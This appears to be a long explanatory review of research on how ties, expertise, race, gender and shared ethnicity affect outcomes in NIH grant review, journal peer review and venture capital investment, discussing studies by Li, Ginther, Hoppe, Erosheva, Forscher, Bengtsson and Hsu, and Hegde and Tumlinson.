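Li measured the quality of each application, funded or not, by counting citations up to 2008 to the papers she matched to it. A paper matched if the applicant published it within about a year of the meeting and its title or abstract contained at least four words from the grant's title. This rule is strict enough to miss papers that acknowledge the grant. In 1999, for example, John Boothroyd of Stanford won a grant for "Genetics of Invasion and Egress in Toxoplasma". Li lists five of his papers from the following months.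 Three acknowledge the grant, but her rule matches only one of the five.

The measure would be misleading if winning a grant itself led to more papers. To check, Li used the fact that each NIH institute has its own cut-off, so a cancer project can go unfunded with the same score that wins money for a diabetes project. Applications just above and just below the cut-off had about the same measured quality.

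She also had to separate the tie from the applicant's quality, because researchers whom many reviewers cite are usually better. Her comparison between permanent and temporary members does this only if both groups cite equally good applicants. Applicants cited by one reviewer had 11.4 later citations on average if that reviewer was permanent and 10.3 if temporary, a difference that could easily be chance. Among applicants cited by two reviewers, those cited only by temporary members looked slightly weaker, so the comparison is good but not perfect.

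Teplitskiy and colleagues report that the gain per permanent member fell from 3.1% in Li's 2013 draft to 2.2% in the published paper. About 21% of applications scored above the cut-off, so a 2.2% gain is roughly half a percentage point. This is far smaller than the effect in China, but the two ties are so different that we can infer little about the two countries from the comparison.

The effect of a tie differed greatly between strong and weak applications. Among the top quarter by measured quality, each additional permanent member with a tie raised the chance of funding by nearly 2 percentage points. In the bottom quarter, it made almost no difference. In the simpler version of the model, Li found evidence of both bias and expertise. When an application's quality rose by 51 citations (one standard deviation), its chance of funding rose by 1.6 percentage points if one permanent member had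 cited the applicant, but by only 0.7 points if one temporary member had. So the committees responded about twice as strongly to quality when an influential permanent member knew the applicant's work.

In Li's model, the lack of an effect on weak applications suggests bias. Better information alone should lower their chances, so if their chances stay the same, bias has probably offset the loss. Among applications for entirely new projects, weak ones with a tie did worse by 0.8 percentage points, while strong ones gained 1.9 points. The estimate for weak applications is quite uncertain, but the pattern makes sense because the panel has less of a track record to judge when a project is new.

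Li ran a second comparison that suggests more favouritism. She followed the same applicants across meetings where different numbers of reviewers had cited them. Each additional reviewer who had cited the applicant, whether permanent or temporary, raised the chance of funding by 0.6 percentage points overall and by 0.4 points for the weakest quarter of applications. This comparison is open to a different error because it holds the scientist constant but not the proposal, and an applicant may have written a better proposal on a topic that more of the panel worked on.

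### Schools of thought

If reviewers favour work like their own, it matters whether they are helping people they know or just agree with them. Teplitskiy and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by studying finished papers instead of grants. The journal *PLOS ONE* asks reviewers to judge only whether a paper is scientifically valid, not whether it is novel or important. The evidence for validity is meant to be in the manuscript, so private knowledge of the author should matter much less than it does for a grant.

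Teplitskiy and colleagues took 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts from 2011 and 2012 and measured how many steps separated each reviewer from the authors in the co-authorship network. Scores rose by about 0.11 points, on a scale from 1 to 4, with each step closer. Loyalty could explain why the authors' own co-authors were generous. But reviewers who had published with one of those co-authors also gave higher scores than more distant reviewers, although neither group had much to gain from doing the authors a favour.

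Teplitskiy and colleagues conclude that the co-author network partly maps schools of thought, groups of scientists who share methods and assumptions. A reviewer from the same school as a paper's authors finds its approach normal, while one from another school finds it doubtful, even if neither reviewer knows the authors. The researchers had no separate measure of a paper's quality, so they can't say which reviewer is right. The reviewers also knew who the authors were, and scientists often know people they have never published with, so some of the favouritism towards distantly connected authors may still have been personal.

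The distinction also matters for Li's result. A reviewer who has cited an applicant probably belongs to the same school, so part of what Li calls bias could be a sincere view about which questions deserve money. In her model, such a view has the same effect as favouring the applicant personally. A committee that wanted the best science would be equally wrong to fund a project whether it did so because the reviewer likes the applicant or because she overrates her own field.

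### Experts who score their own subject lower

Other studies find that closeness hurts applicants. In an experiment published in 2016, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran a grant competition at a leading research university and randomly assigned evaluators to proposals, producing 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators did not know whose proposals they were reading. They gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, and also to very novel ones. Boudreau and colleagues considered whether experts were marking down rivals, but found that the pattern did not fit self-interest. More likely, people who know a subject well notice more of what could go wrong.

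Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016), in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, found that reviewers with closer expertise were also harsher when they could see the applicant's name. They analysed 1,450 evaluations of 725 biomedical applications, measuring expertise by the reviewers' own ratings of how well they knew the subject. The relationship varied with the seniority of the reviewer and the applicant, which Gallo and colleagues take as a hint that social networks have some influence on the scores.

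Rivalry seems to lower scores when reviewers compete for the same money. *Community review* examines an open-science funding programme in which 65% of the reviewers had applied with projects of their own, and these reviewers gave clearly lower scores than the others. Subject expertise was associated with slightly higher scores there, contrary to Boudreau and colleagues' result. The Canadian data also conflict with that result, since applications scored 0.07 points lower when both main reviewers came from a different scientific domain.

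These findings conflict with Li's less than they seem to, because knowing a subject is different from having cited the applicant. Scientists mostly cite work they find useful, so the reviewers in Li's study who had cited an applicant had already shown some respect for them. An evaluator who doesn't know whose proposal she is reading can use her knowledge of the subject but can't reward the applicant for past work. Boudreau and colleagues also measured an earlier stage, the scores evaluators gave alone, while Li observed only the panel's final decision, after members had heard each other's arguments. An expert could list more flaws than anyone else in her written review and still persuade the panel to fund the project.

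When a funder replaces insiders with experts who have no tie to the applicant, scores in the applicant's field may fall even if the insiders had not been favouring anyone. If experts in the subject review some fields and generalists review others, the fields reviewed by experts could be at a disadvantage.

### Whether the favoured work was better

Li tested this by simulating what would have happened if committees had treated applicants with ties to permanent members as though they had none. The simulation kept the number of grants at each meeting the same but changed the ranking of applications. About 2,500 of 93,558 applications would have had a different result, and the number of grants to applicants with such ties would have fallen by 3%. The funded projects would have produced 3.1% fewer citations and 2.7% fewer papers, and the number of papers in the top 1% by citations would have fallen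 from 590 to 572.

This benefit is small, and Li writes cautiously in the published abstract that the gains from expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias. The simulation removes the reviewers' expertise and bias together, and shows that the NIH was slightly better off with their influence than without it. A committee that could keep their knowledge and ignore their preferences should do better still.

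Citations are also a rough measure of what the NIH wants. At least three-quarters of both funded and unfunded applications had no citations at all under Li's matching rule, so most of the result depends on a minority of very successful projects. Papers on topics that many people work on tend to get more citations, whether or not the research ever helps a patient. If a panel knowingly funds a small field that few people cite, its choice will look like a mistake by this measure. Using citations to measure both the tie and the outcome is also somewhat circular, because reviewers who cited an applicant's earlier papers are likely to cite the next ones. Li's comparison between permanent and temporary members should remove much of this problem, since both kinds had cited the applicant.

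The simulation also cannot capture people who never apply. In the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li worries about a student from a minority or at a rural institution who sees a "clubby" field and decides not to enter it. Such a loss of talent could be larger than 3% of citations, and application records would not show it.

In China, the favoured applicants' work looks worse. Hu and Huang found that connected researchers published about as many papers as other grant winners, but after the award they had 9% fewer first-author papers and 15% fewer citations to those papers. They were also behind before the award, so the panels could have seen it. These are only averages, but a group that wins more often and then does worse was probably held to a lower standard. However, senior scientists in many fields put their names last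 on papers, so if the connected researchers were more senior, counting first authorships would understate their contribution.

An older result from journal publishing is more favourable to connections. According to Teplitskiy and colleagues, Laband and Piette found in 1994 that articles in economics journals received about four more citations on average if the author and the editor had a university in common. An editor can use her contacts to attract good papers that might have gone elsewhere, whereas a grant panel mostly chooses among the applications it receives.

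The Swedish, Canadian and European studies did not follow the projects after the decision, so we still don't know whether a shared employer or nationality helps reviewers find better work. The ERC scores make this doubtful for nationality. On present evidence, applicants gain from having colleagues, former collaborators or compatriots on a panel, and in the one case where researchers checked the results, the applicants who benefited did weaker work. Applicants also gain from reviewers who have cited them, but mainly if their applications are strong, and these ties seem to make the funded research slightly better. Reviewers who only share an applicant's subject are more likely to lower their scores, especially if they are competing for the same money.

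## How much of the race and gender gaps in NIH awards arises in review

Black applicants win R01 grants at a much lower rate than white applicants, and nearly all of the gap appears in reviewers' scores. Reviewers may not have caused the gap, because the applications also differ in topic and the applicants differ in publication record and employer. Researchers disagree about how to treat those differences. Women apply for new R01s less than men do, but those who apply win at about the same rate.

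Reviewers show homophily if they score applicants who resemble them higher than other reviewers score the same applicants. Testing for it requires knowing who the reviewers were, but most studies of the NIH gap record only the applicants' race and gender. A gap between groups is not in itself evidence of homophily, because it could be just as large if reviewers of every race marked Black applicants down by the same amount.

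### The size of the gap

The debate began in 2011 with an analysis of 83,188 applications for new R01s, submitted between 2000 and 2006 by scientists with PhDs at American institutions. Black scientists submitted 1.4% of the applications, and theirs were 13.2 percentage points less likely to win funding than white scientists' applications. Adjusting for education, employer, earlier NIH grants, publications and citations reduced the gap to 10.4 points. Some of the same researchers later wrote *Publications as predictors of racial and ethnic differences in NIH research awards* (Ginther, Basner and colleagues, 2018).

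Later papers disagree about the Black award rate in that period. *NIH peer review* (Erosheva, Grant and colleagues, 2020) puts it at 16.1%, while *Racial inequity in grant funding from the US National Institutes of Health* (Taffe and Gilpin) puts it at 17.1%. The original numbers support 16.1%. White scientists won 29.3% of the time, and the Black rate was 13.2 points lower. The 2011 analysis also counted 185 awards to Black applicants, where the white rate would have produced 337, which also implies 16.1%. White applicants were therefore about 1.8 times as likely to win, slightly more than the 1.7 times that Taffe and Gilpin report.

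Applications from Asian scientists were 3.9 percentage points less likely to win than those from white scientists. Among scientists who were American citizens when they got their PhD, this gap was half as large and could have been due to chance, while the gap for Black scientists did not change. Ginther and colleagues suggest that reviewers may be biased against foreign training. That would fit the results from the European Research Council, where reviewers favoured applicants working in the reviewers' own countries. In *Systemic racial disparities in funding rates at the National Science Foundation*, Chen, Kahanamoku and colleagues (2022) found that the foundation funded 31.3% of proposals from white scientists and 22.7% of those from Asian scientists in 2019. These rates are not adjusted for topic or record.

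Between 2011 and 2015, NIH funded 10.7% of R01 applications from Black scientists and 17.7% of those from white scientists, according to *Topic choice contributes to the lower rate of NIH awards* (Hoppe, Litovitz and colleagues, 2019). That gap of 7 percentage points was down from 13 in an earlier study, mainly because award rates had fallen for everyone. Black applicants were 60% as likely as white applicants to be funded, up from 55%, and even that change may mean little because the two studies counted applications differently. For 2014 to 2016, Erosheva and colleagues found rates of 10.2% for Black applicants and 18.5% for white applicants.

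The overall success rate of applications for R01s and similar grants has since fallen, from 21.6% in fiscal year 2023 to 13.0% in fiscal year 2025 (NIH, 2026). NIH staff have also reported funding rates by race and ethnicity, for example in Lauer and Roychowdhury (2024). But NIH defines the funding rate as the share of applicants who win at least one grant in a year. A scientist who submits three applications and wins one counts as a success, so these rates are not comparable with the success rates above. In April 2026, NIH was adding figures for 2025 to its public Data Book (NIH, 2026), but it is unclear whether it will continue to publish success rates by race and sex.

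The number of lead scientists with NIH grants fell by 4.0% between 2024 and 2025, according to CIDRAP's *In 2025, the number of NIH-backed PIs and fellows declined*. Patterson, in *NIH funding for Black and Hispanic researchers dropped sharply in 2025*, reports that the number fell by 9.8% among Black scientists and 7.3% among Hispanic scientists. These figures count people with grants rather than measure award rates, so they would fall if reviewers became harsher, if fewer Black and Hispanic scientists applied, or if more of their existing grants ended.

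### Where applications drop out

Hoppe and colleagues followed 157,549 applications for new and renewed R01s through each stage of the process. The table shows where Black and white scientists' results differed.

| Stage, 2011 to 2015 | Black scientists | White scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Applications that reached discussion | 44.0% | 57.4% |
| Average score after discussion (10 is best, 90 worst) | 38.4 | 35.2 |
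| Share funded among applications in the 15th to 24th percentile | 25.2% | 26.6% |
| Unfunded new applications that scientists resubmitted | 36.8% | 43.3% |
| All applications that won funding | 10.7% | 17.7% |

Of every 1,000 applications from white scientists, 574 reached discussion and 177 were funded. For Black scientists, the numbers were 440 and 107. If Black scientists' applications had reached discussion as often as white scientists' did, and the same share of those discussed had been funded as before, about 140 would have been funded, closing nearly half the gap. This is probably an overestimate, because the extra applications would have been the ones reviewers liked least. Most of the rest of the gap comes from worse scores after discussion.

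The older data also suggest that the first cut, when some applications are denied a final score, matters a lot. Ginther and colleagues found that Black applicants were 12.3 percentage points less likely to receive a final score, after adjusting for their records. Among applications that received one, the remaining gap in awards was 4.7 points and could have been due to chance.

Institute staff, who make the final decisions, seem to add little or nothing to the race gap, since they funded Black and white scientists with similar scores about equally often. Taffe and Gilpin dispute this. They estimate that, among applications scored between the 35th and 59th percentiles, institutes funded about 119 from white scientists and none from Black scientists.

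But institutes funded fewer than 1% of white scientists' applications in that range. At a similar rate, even several hundred applications from Black scientists would have produced only one or two awards, so zero is weak evidence of unequal treatment. Between the 20th and 34th percentiles, institutes funded Black scientists slightly more often than white scientists, though that difference could also be due to chance. Taffe and Gilpin have better support for their claim that institutes had room to narrow the gap, since the 119 exceptions equaled almost half the total number of awards to Black scientists.

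Black scientists resubmitted fewer of their rejected applications, and the 2011 analysis had suggested resubmission as a possible place to help. Hoppe and colleagues found that this difference mostly disappeared among applicants with similar scores. Scientists of both races tend not to resubmit after a bad score, and Black scientists get bad scores more often.

Erosheva and colleagues looked at an earlier step, the scores that assigned reviewers give before the meeting. Each reviewer scores an application from 1 (best) to 9 on five criteria: the significance of the problem, the investigators, the innovation, the approach and the research environment. The reviewer then gives an overall score and can weigh the criteria as she likes, so she could disadvantage Black applicants by giving extra weight to the criteria on which they scored worst.

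To test this, Erosheva and colleagues matched 890 applications from Black scientists with 1,676 from white scientists of the same gender, career stage, degree type and broad area of science, at institutions with similar amounts of NIH funding. Matching cut the gap in award rates by 56%, but white scientists still won grants 15.4% of the time, compared with 11.6% for Black scientists. Black applicants' overall preliminary scores were 0.47 points worse, or 0.35 points worse after further adjustments. Near the cut-off, 0.3 points can move an application from the 15th percentile to the 20th, which is often enough to lose the grant.

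When Erosheva and colleagues compared applications with the same scores on the five criteria, the racial difference in overall scores almost vanished. The paper's subtitle states that criterion scores "completely account for" the disparity, but this doesn't rule out reviewer bias, because the same reviewer gives both kinds of score. If a reviewer has a vague low opinion of an applicant and marks down the approach because of it, the criterion scores will fully account for that bias. Black applicants did worse on all five criteria even after matching, and Erosheva and colleagues do not claim to know why.

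Unlike the home-town advantage in the Chinese academies, the racial gap at the NIH exists before the panel meets, so the panel's discussion cannot be its main source.

### Publication records

The 2011 analysis had matched applicants to their papers by name, which missed many of the papers. Ginther and colleagues later used the biographical sketches, the short CVs that reviewers read. They recorded nearly 54,000 publications by hand from 2,397 applications, about 600 each from Asian, Black, Hispanic and white scientists.

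Black applicants listed two or three fewer papers than white applicants, and their papers appeared in less prominent journals. Among applicants who didn't win a grant, Black applicants' papers had less than half as many citations as white applicants' papers. The gap in award rates was 13.4 percentage points before adjusting for these differences. It fell to 9.5 after Ginther and colleagues accounted for journals and the applicant's position in the list of authors, to 8.1 after they added citation measures, and to 6.9 after they added the employer's funding rank, earlier NIH grants and other details.

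The share of the gap that publications explain is hard to determine. One of Ginther and colleagues' models explains 40% of the gap, nearly all of it through publications. A model with better information on earlier NIH grants explains 52%, but publications account for only half of that explained portion and the grants for 38% of it. Taffe and Gilpin therefore say that publications explain about a quarter of the gap. All these estimates are based on the same applications. Scientists with grants can publish more, and scientists who publish more win more grants, so the share attributed to one depends on how well the model measures the other.

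Among scientists who had never held a major NIH grant, the remaining gap was 4.6 points and could have been due to chance. But the test was weak, even though the sample included almost every Black scientist who applied in those years.

Ginther and colleagues also ran a simulation in which Black applicants had the publication record of an average grant winner and white applicants had the average record of everyone who applied. The predicted gap for new investigators almost disappeared. In the model, then, a Black new investigator needed a winner's publication record to have about the same chance of an award as a white new investigator with an average applicant's record.

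The records suggest that Black and white applicants' careers diverge early. The two groups had published about the same number of papers during their PhD and postdoctoral years, but other scientists cited the Black applicants' papers less than half as often. Black applicants had attended leading PhD institutions about as often as white applicants but were less likely to work at a leading institution later. They also had fewer co-authors. Ginther and colleagues think that Black applicants may have received worse advice from mentors about research topics and where to publish, and that universities may ask them to do more mentoring and committee work.

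Professional networks could explain part of the racial gap. Applicants whose main co-authors published highly cited papers were more likely to win awards, but accounting for this did not reduce the gap. This is only a rough test, because it measures how successful an applicant's co-authors are rather than whether they know the reviewers. Applicants who had served on an NIH review committee were also 9.4 percentage points more likely to win. They may have made friends on the panels or learned what reviewers look for, but NIH also tends to choose reviewers who are already successful.

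### Topics and institutes

Hoppe and colleagues used software to sort applications into 150 topics by their wording. More than a third of Black scientists' applications fell into eight topics, six of which had below-average award rates. Black scientists more often proposed research with human subjects, especially on health disparities, prevention and patient care. Award rates ranged from 7.5% for a topic on fertility and the ovary to 28.7% for one on smell.

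The paper's abstract attributes over 20% of the funding gap to topic choice, but this figure applies only to applications that reached discussion. Among those, accounting for topic reduced the racial gap in awards from 3.2 points to 2.5. At the earlier stage, when reviewers decide which applications to discuss, it reduced the gap only from 8.6 points to 8.2. White scientists who chose the unpopular topics also did worse than average, but Black scientists did worse than white scientists within both popular and unpopular topics.

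Hoppe and colleagues found that, among funded projects, the topics with the lowest award rates typically produced more influential papers than those with the highest. This would make sense if reviewers held the unpopular topics to a higher standard, rather than rightly rejecting less valuable research. But the comparison is between typical funded projects, not those near the funding cutoff.

Two years later, NIH researchers, including one of Hoppe's co-authors, offered a different explanation. Lauer, Doyle and colleagues reanalysed 96,697 of the applications, leaving out resubmissions and renewals, in *Associations of topic-specific peer review outcomes and institute and center award rates* (2021). Half of the applications from Black scientists were on 15 of 148 topics. Reviewers discussed, if anything, a slightly larger share of the applications on these topics (47.2%, against 45.8% for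 the others), but NIH funded a smaller share (8.2% against 8.8%).

The difference came from which institutes received the applications. NIH's institutes and centres vary in budget and in how many applications they receive. The National Eye Institute funded 15.5% of its applications. The National Institute on Minority Health and Health Disparities, where almost 15% of applications came from Black scientists, funded 6.2%. After Lauer and colleagues accounted for each institute's award rate, an application's topic no longer made a difference.

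So reviewers probably don't dislike the topics that Black scientists tend to choose. NIH spends less on those topics relative to demand, which puts Black scientists at a disadvantage even if every reviewer is fair. But this explains only a small part of the racial gap. Lauer and colleagues' estimate of the gap fell by 14% when they accounted for institutes' award rates, and by 5% when they accounted for topic alone.

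### An experiment with changed names

Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *Little race or gender bias in an experiment of initial review*, applied the altered-names design to 48 real R01 proposals. They made four versions of each, with names that suggested a white man, a white woman, a Black man or a Black woman. They asked 412 scientists to write initial reviews of three proposals each. The names made little or no difference to the scores, and Forscher and colleagues concluded that any bias must have been negligible.

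The result is unsurprising if bias affects some kinds of judgement more than others. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *No race or gender bias seen in initial NIH grant reviews*, Cox points out that people are less prone to bias when they have a lot of information, take their time and have to justify their decisions. Writing a long critique of a grant proposal involves all three. Forscher and colleagues did not test the panel meeting, where members who haven't studied the application also vote.

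The proposals were also unusually good. NIH had funded all 48, according to The Scientist's *Study finds no race or gender bias in grant peer review* and Hoppe and colleagues, while Chemistry World reports that it had funded half. Either way, they were much stronger than the normal pool, in which most applications fail. Reviewers who give white applicants the benefit of the doubt on mediocre proposals might still treat excellent ones equally, although Chemistry World reports that the pattern was the same whatever the quality of the proposal.

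Some reviewers realised what the experiment was about, and Taffe and Gilpin also object that people who suspect they are being tested for racism may be careful to avoid it. Names such as Latonya Jackson and Darnell Washington may have made the purpose easier to guess. Forscher and colleagues could not rule this out completely, because they did not systematically find out what each reviewer suspected.

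Even with these limits, the experiment makes it less likely that the racial gap in scores comes mostly from reviewers reacting to applicants' names. In real preliminary reviews, Black applicants' scores are 0.35 to 0.7 points worse than white applicants', depending on how closely researchers match the two groups. Changing the name on a good proposal doesn't produce a difference nearly that large. The gap probably comes mostly from other differences between the applications, or from what reviewers know about the applicants. Like other experiments that alter names, this one could not test the effect of reviewers knowing the applicants, and the reviewers were told not to look up the references.

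### Whether controls explain bias or hide it

The biomedical scientists Taffe and Gilpin accuse NIH of trying to explain the gap away. They argue that, because of cumulative advantage, an applicant's record partly reflects how earlier reviewers treated her, so a study that adjusts for that record may remove some of the bias it was meant to measure.

Suppose two groups of 100 scientists each are equally good. In the first round, biased reviewers fund 30 from one group and 20 from the other. In the second round, new reviewers look only at past success, and fund 40% of the earlier winners and 20% of everyone else. The first group now wins 26 grants and the second wins 24. A researcher who compares scientists with the same record will find no gap in the second round. She can correctly conclude that the new reviewers treated equal records equally, but the second group still wins fewer grants because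 of the bias in the first round.

Researchers who use these controls mostly accept this. Ginther and colleagues write that explaining the gap does not solve the problem, and that bias may have affected the mentoring and networks available to Black scientists. Hoppe and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which scientists who study unpopular topics win fewer grants and so have fewer resources for their next application.

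Whether to adjust for applicants' records depends on the question. Reviewers are supposed to consider whether an applicant can carry out the project, so a study of whether they apply the same standard to everyone has to compare applicants with similar records. A study of how much being Black disadvantages a scientist over a whole career shouldn't adjust for everything that happened before the application. But the raw gap isn't a good measure of that disadvantage either, because using it would attribute every difference between the groups to discrimination.

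The gap that remains after adjustment is also not a measure of bias, because these researchers, unlike Li, had no independent measure of proposal quality. If Black scientists had less help writing proposals, fair reviewers would give them lower scores, and the data would look the same as if the reviewers were prejudiced.

Hoppe and colleagues looked at scientists' work before and after they won their first major NIH grant. Before the award, Black winners had fewer highly influential papers than white winners, but this difference narrowed significantly in the work the grant funded. Black winners' earlier records may therefore have understated what they could do with proper funding, in which case a reviewer who relied on those records would have been too pessimistic. The narrowing could also be partly a statistical effect, because groups that start far apart on a noisy measure often end up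 closer together.

A little under half of the gap in Erosheva and colleagues' sample remained after they matched applicants on career stage, employer and field. They did not match on publication records, and differences in those would probably explain some of the remainder. It seems likely that reviewers treat some applications from Black scientists worse than equally good ones from other scientists, but these studies cannot show how often.

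Taffe and Gilpin argue that NIH doesn't need to know the cause before it acts. In 2007, NIH introduced an easier funding cut-off for early-career scientists without first investigating why they were doing badly. They think it could do the same for Black scientists, who submit so few applications that white scientists' success rate would hardly change.

### Women's applications

In a 2016 follow-up to the 2011 analysis, the same team examined gender and added applications from physicians, for a total of 97,877 applications. Among applicants with PhDs, white women won 28.7% of the time and white men 28.8%. After the team adjusted for applicants' records and other factors, women with PhDs were 1.3 percentage points more likely to win than men with PhDs. There was no clear difference among physicians.

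Women of colour did worse than white women, mostly because of the racial gap. After the same adjustments, Black women with PhDs were 9.6 percentage points less likely to win than white women with PhDs, and the gap among women physicians was 12.9 points. Black women did slightly better than Black men among PhDs and worse among physicians, but either difference could be due to chance. The data therefore show little sign of an extra penalty in review for being both Black and a woman.

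These comparisons cover only new projects. Ginther and colleagues cite earlier research showing that women are less likely to win renewals, which continue an existing R01. This matters because experienced scientists with more renewals also win more new grants. A renewal application gives reviewers a longer record to judge, which may partly explain the difference.

Women also apply less. Women with PhDs were 1.9 percentage points less likely than men ever to have won an R01, but this difference disappeared once the team accounted for how many applications they had submitted. Young women with PhDs were 2.7 points more likely than young men to stop applying after one unsuccessful application. Young Black scientists with PhDs were 16.7 points more likely to do so than their white counterparts. If weaker applicants tend to stop applying, the women who continue will be better on average than the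 men, and women could be held to a higher standard even when award rates are equal.

Even if men and women are equally successful per application, they may not receive equal funding, because the size and number of their grants can differ. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* reports that women usually ask for less money. *Strategies to Prevent or Reduce Gender Bias in Peer Review*, however, reports that women's individual awards at the NIH were larger than men's, while men held more grants at any one time.

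Women seem to do worse when reviewers judge the scientist more than the project. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* finds that men and women have similar success rates in most programmes, including the European Research Council's grants for early-career researchers, but not in those that focus on the quality of the researcher. For example, the Canadian Institutes of Health Research created a Foundation Grant that emphasises applicants' track records. In a 2015 pilot competition, mid- and late-career women were less likely than men to win one.

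Reviewers may undervalue women's records, or the records may differ because women had fewer grants and less help earlier. In both cases, a funder can change who wins by rewording its criteria, without changing its reviewers.

Experiments have found no evidence that a woman's name lowers a proposal's score. Forscher and colleagues found no such effect, and in *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*, reviewers gave women better scores than men for proposals with weaknesses. Neither experiment included a panel discussion, so women could still be at a disadvantage at a later stage.

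### Who the reviewers were

Black scientists made up 2.4% of the reviewers in Hoppe and colleagues' data and 2.1% of the applicants, so they were not underrepresented among reviewers relative to applicants. But if NIH assigned three reviewers to each application at random, only about 7% of applications would have at least one Black reviewer. According to Taffe and Gilpin, 78% of reviewers who reported their race were white, so about 99% of applications would have at least one white reviewer. If reviewers favoured applicants of their own race even slightly, white applicants would therefore benefit far more often than Black applicants.

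This shows only that homophily could produce a gap. *Analysis by Gender and Race and Ethnicity of Reviewers and Awardees* (Boyer, Essien and colleagues, 2023) does include the reviewers' race and gender. It covers 664 reviewers and 146 funded proposals from 2018 to 2020 at the Veterans Health Administration, which runs its own research grants in much the same way as the NIH. On panels in the top half for share of minority reviewers, the odds that a winner came from a minority were about three times as high as on other panels. The odds that a winner was a woman were about five times as high on the quarter of panels with the most women as on the quarter with the fewest.

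Boyer and colleagues had no data on unsuccessful applicants, so they couldn't calculate success rates. A panel on women's health, for example, may have more women among both its reviewers and its applicants, and would then fund more women even if its reviewers were impartial. The sample was also small, with only 25 winners from minorities, and the researchers had to infer race from photographs and surnames.

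A better test would compare different reviewers' scores for the same application, as Fuchs-Schündeln and Holub did for nationality. NIH has the necessary records. But Erosheva and colleagues' three years of data contain only 2,926 reviews of applications from Black scientists. If 2.4% of those came from Black reviewers, there would be only about 70 such reviews, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. It would be much easier to test whether women and men score women's applications differently.

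## Whether startups backed through shared ethnicity or university do better

Startups go public more often when a founder and an investor attended the same university. It is unclear whether shared ethnicity helps or hurts, because two large American studies reached opposite conclusions. Both ties affect who gets money. Their effect on results is harder to measure, because researchers can see whether a startup went public or was bought but seldom what its investors earned.

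### Two studies of shared ethnicity

Bengtsson and Hsu (2015), in *Ethnic Matching in the U.S. Venture Capital Market*, studied 9,079 pairings of an American venture firm with a startup it had backed. They used surnames to identify founders and investors from eight groups: Chinese, Hispanic, Indian, Japanese, Jewish, Korean, Russian and Vietnamese. They counted a pairing as co-ethnic if any founder belonged to the same group as any of the firm's active partners, which was true of 5.2% of the pairings.

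Their estimates imply that shared ethnicity made an investment about a quarter more likely, compared with other deals in the same month and industry. When they also required the deals to be in the same state, the increase fell to about a seventh, so part of the pattern probably comes from where people live and work.

Co-ethnic investors also committed more to the startups they backed. They took a board seat 74% of the time, compared with 58% for other investors, and joined the startup's first funding round 54% of the time, compared with 44%. They invested $12 million on average, compared with $8.9 million, and their contracts gave them less protection if the startup did badly.

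Bengtsson and Hsu checked in 2009 how investments made before 2003 had turned out. About 17% of the startups had gone public, but those with a co-ethnic investor were 5 to 6 percentage points less likely to have done so. The difference was 7 to 9 points when that investor had a board seat. They suggest that investors may overrate founders from their own group, feel pressure from their community to support them, or question them too little at board meetings.

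Hegde and Tumlinson (2014), in *Does Social Proximity Enhance Business Partnerships?*, found the opposite. The paper is the full version of the study they later summarised, and covers 2,687 venture firms and 11,235 startups between 1991 and 2010. They sorted about 22,000 investors and 85,000 startup executives into ten ethnic groups by first name and surname, and counted the pairs of an investor and an executive from the same group.

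Each additional pair with a shared ethnic background raised the chance that a firm invested in a startup by 0.04 percentage points, a 16% increase relative to the average chance of 0.25%. The effect came from groups with distinctive names, such as Chinese, Indian, Jewish and South European. Sharing an Anglo-Celtic or West European background made no clear difference, perhaps because these backgrounds are so common in American business that they do little to predict whom a person knows.

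Each additional pair from the distinctive groups also raised the chance of a successful exit (an IPO or an acquisition) by 3.1 percentage points. When Tumlinson and Hegde compared startups within the same firm's portfolio, the increase was 2.5 points. The startups that went public also did slightly better in the following year, so there is no sign that investors had taken weak companies public.

### Why a fair investor may accept weaker-looking startups

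Both studies found that co-ethnic investors invest earlier, when a startup has less of a track record. In Tumlinson and Hegde's data, a co-ethnic pair raised the chance of an investment by 0.03 percentage points in the first funding round and by 0.01 points in the second and third. By the fourth round, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. Startups with a co-ethnic investor also closed their first round 901 days after incorporating, compared with 985 days for the rest.

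Early startups are riskier. Of those that raised a first round, 7.7% went public, compared with 12.2% of those that raised a fourth. Co-ethnic investors therefore seem willing to back startups that look less likely to succeed. This could be favouritism, but in Tumlinson and Hegde's model, an investor who cares only about money might do the same.

The reasoning is easiest to follow in a simplified version. An investor gives each startup a score, but she knows that her scores are unreliable, so she adjusts them towards the average:

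estimated quality = average + k × (score − average).

Here k is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when she can judge a founder more reliably. Suppose the average startup has a quality of 50 and she only wants startups that she expects to reach 70. With strangers, her k is 0.5, so a stranger needs a score of 90. With founders from her own ethnic group, her k is 0.8, so a score of 75 is enough. If she also expects that working better with these founders after the deal will add 4 points of quality, she will accept a score of 70, because she still expects the startup to reach a quality of 70.

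Like any information advantage, this helps insiders only if the bar is above the average, as it normally is in venture capital.

In this example, the startups she funds from her own group also do better on average. If quality has a standard deviation of 20, and we ignore any help after the deal, she will fund about 13% of founders from her own group and 8% of strangers. The funded startups will have an average quality of 79 in her own group and 76 among strangers. So co-ethnic founders can get funded more often, look weaker on paper and still do better, even when the investor holds everyone to the same bar.

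But this only works if she really can judge founders from her own group more accurately. Suppose she believes that her k is 0.8 when it is actually 0.5. She will still accept a founder from her own group with a score of 75, but that startup's expected quality is only 62.5. An overconfident investor and a well-informed one can therefore make the same choices and differ only in their results, so it is frustrating that the two studies agree about the choices but disagree about the results.

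### Why the two studies disagree

The studies measure quite different things, as the table shows.

| | Bengtsson and Hsu | Tumlinson and Hegde |
|---|---|---|
| People on the startup's side | Founders, about 1.6 per startup | Executives, about 7.6 per startup |
| Ethnic groups | Eight minorities | Ten groups, including several European ones |
| Investments with a co-ethnic pair | 5% | 47%, counting only distinctive groups |
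| Startups that went public | 17% | 8% of those with a first round |
| Effect on exits | 5 to 9 points fewer IPOs | 2.5 to 3.1 points more IPOs and acquisitions per pair |

The most important difference is probably whether a study counts founders or executives. A founder's shared ethnicity with an investor predates the investment, but an executive may have joined later, and venture investors often help hire executives. If a thriving startup keeps hiring and its investors recommend people they know, some co-ethnic pairs will be a result of success rather than a cause. Tumlinson and Hegde adjust for the number of executives, which should remove only part of this problem.

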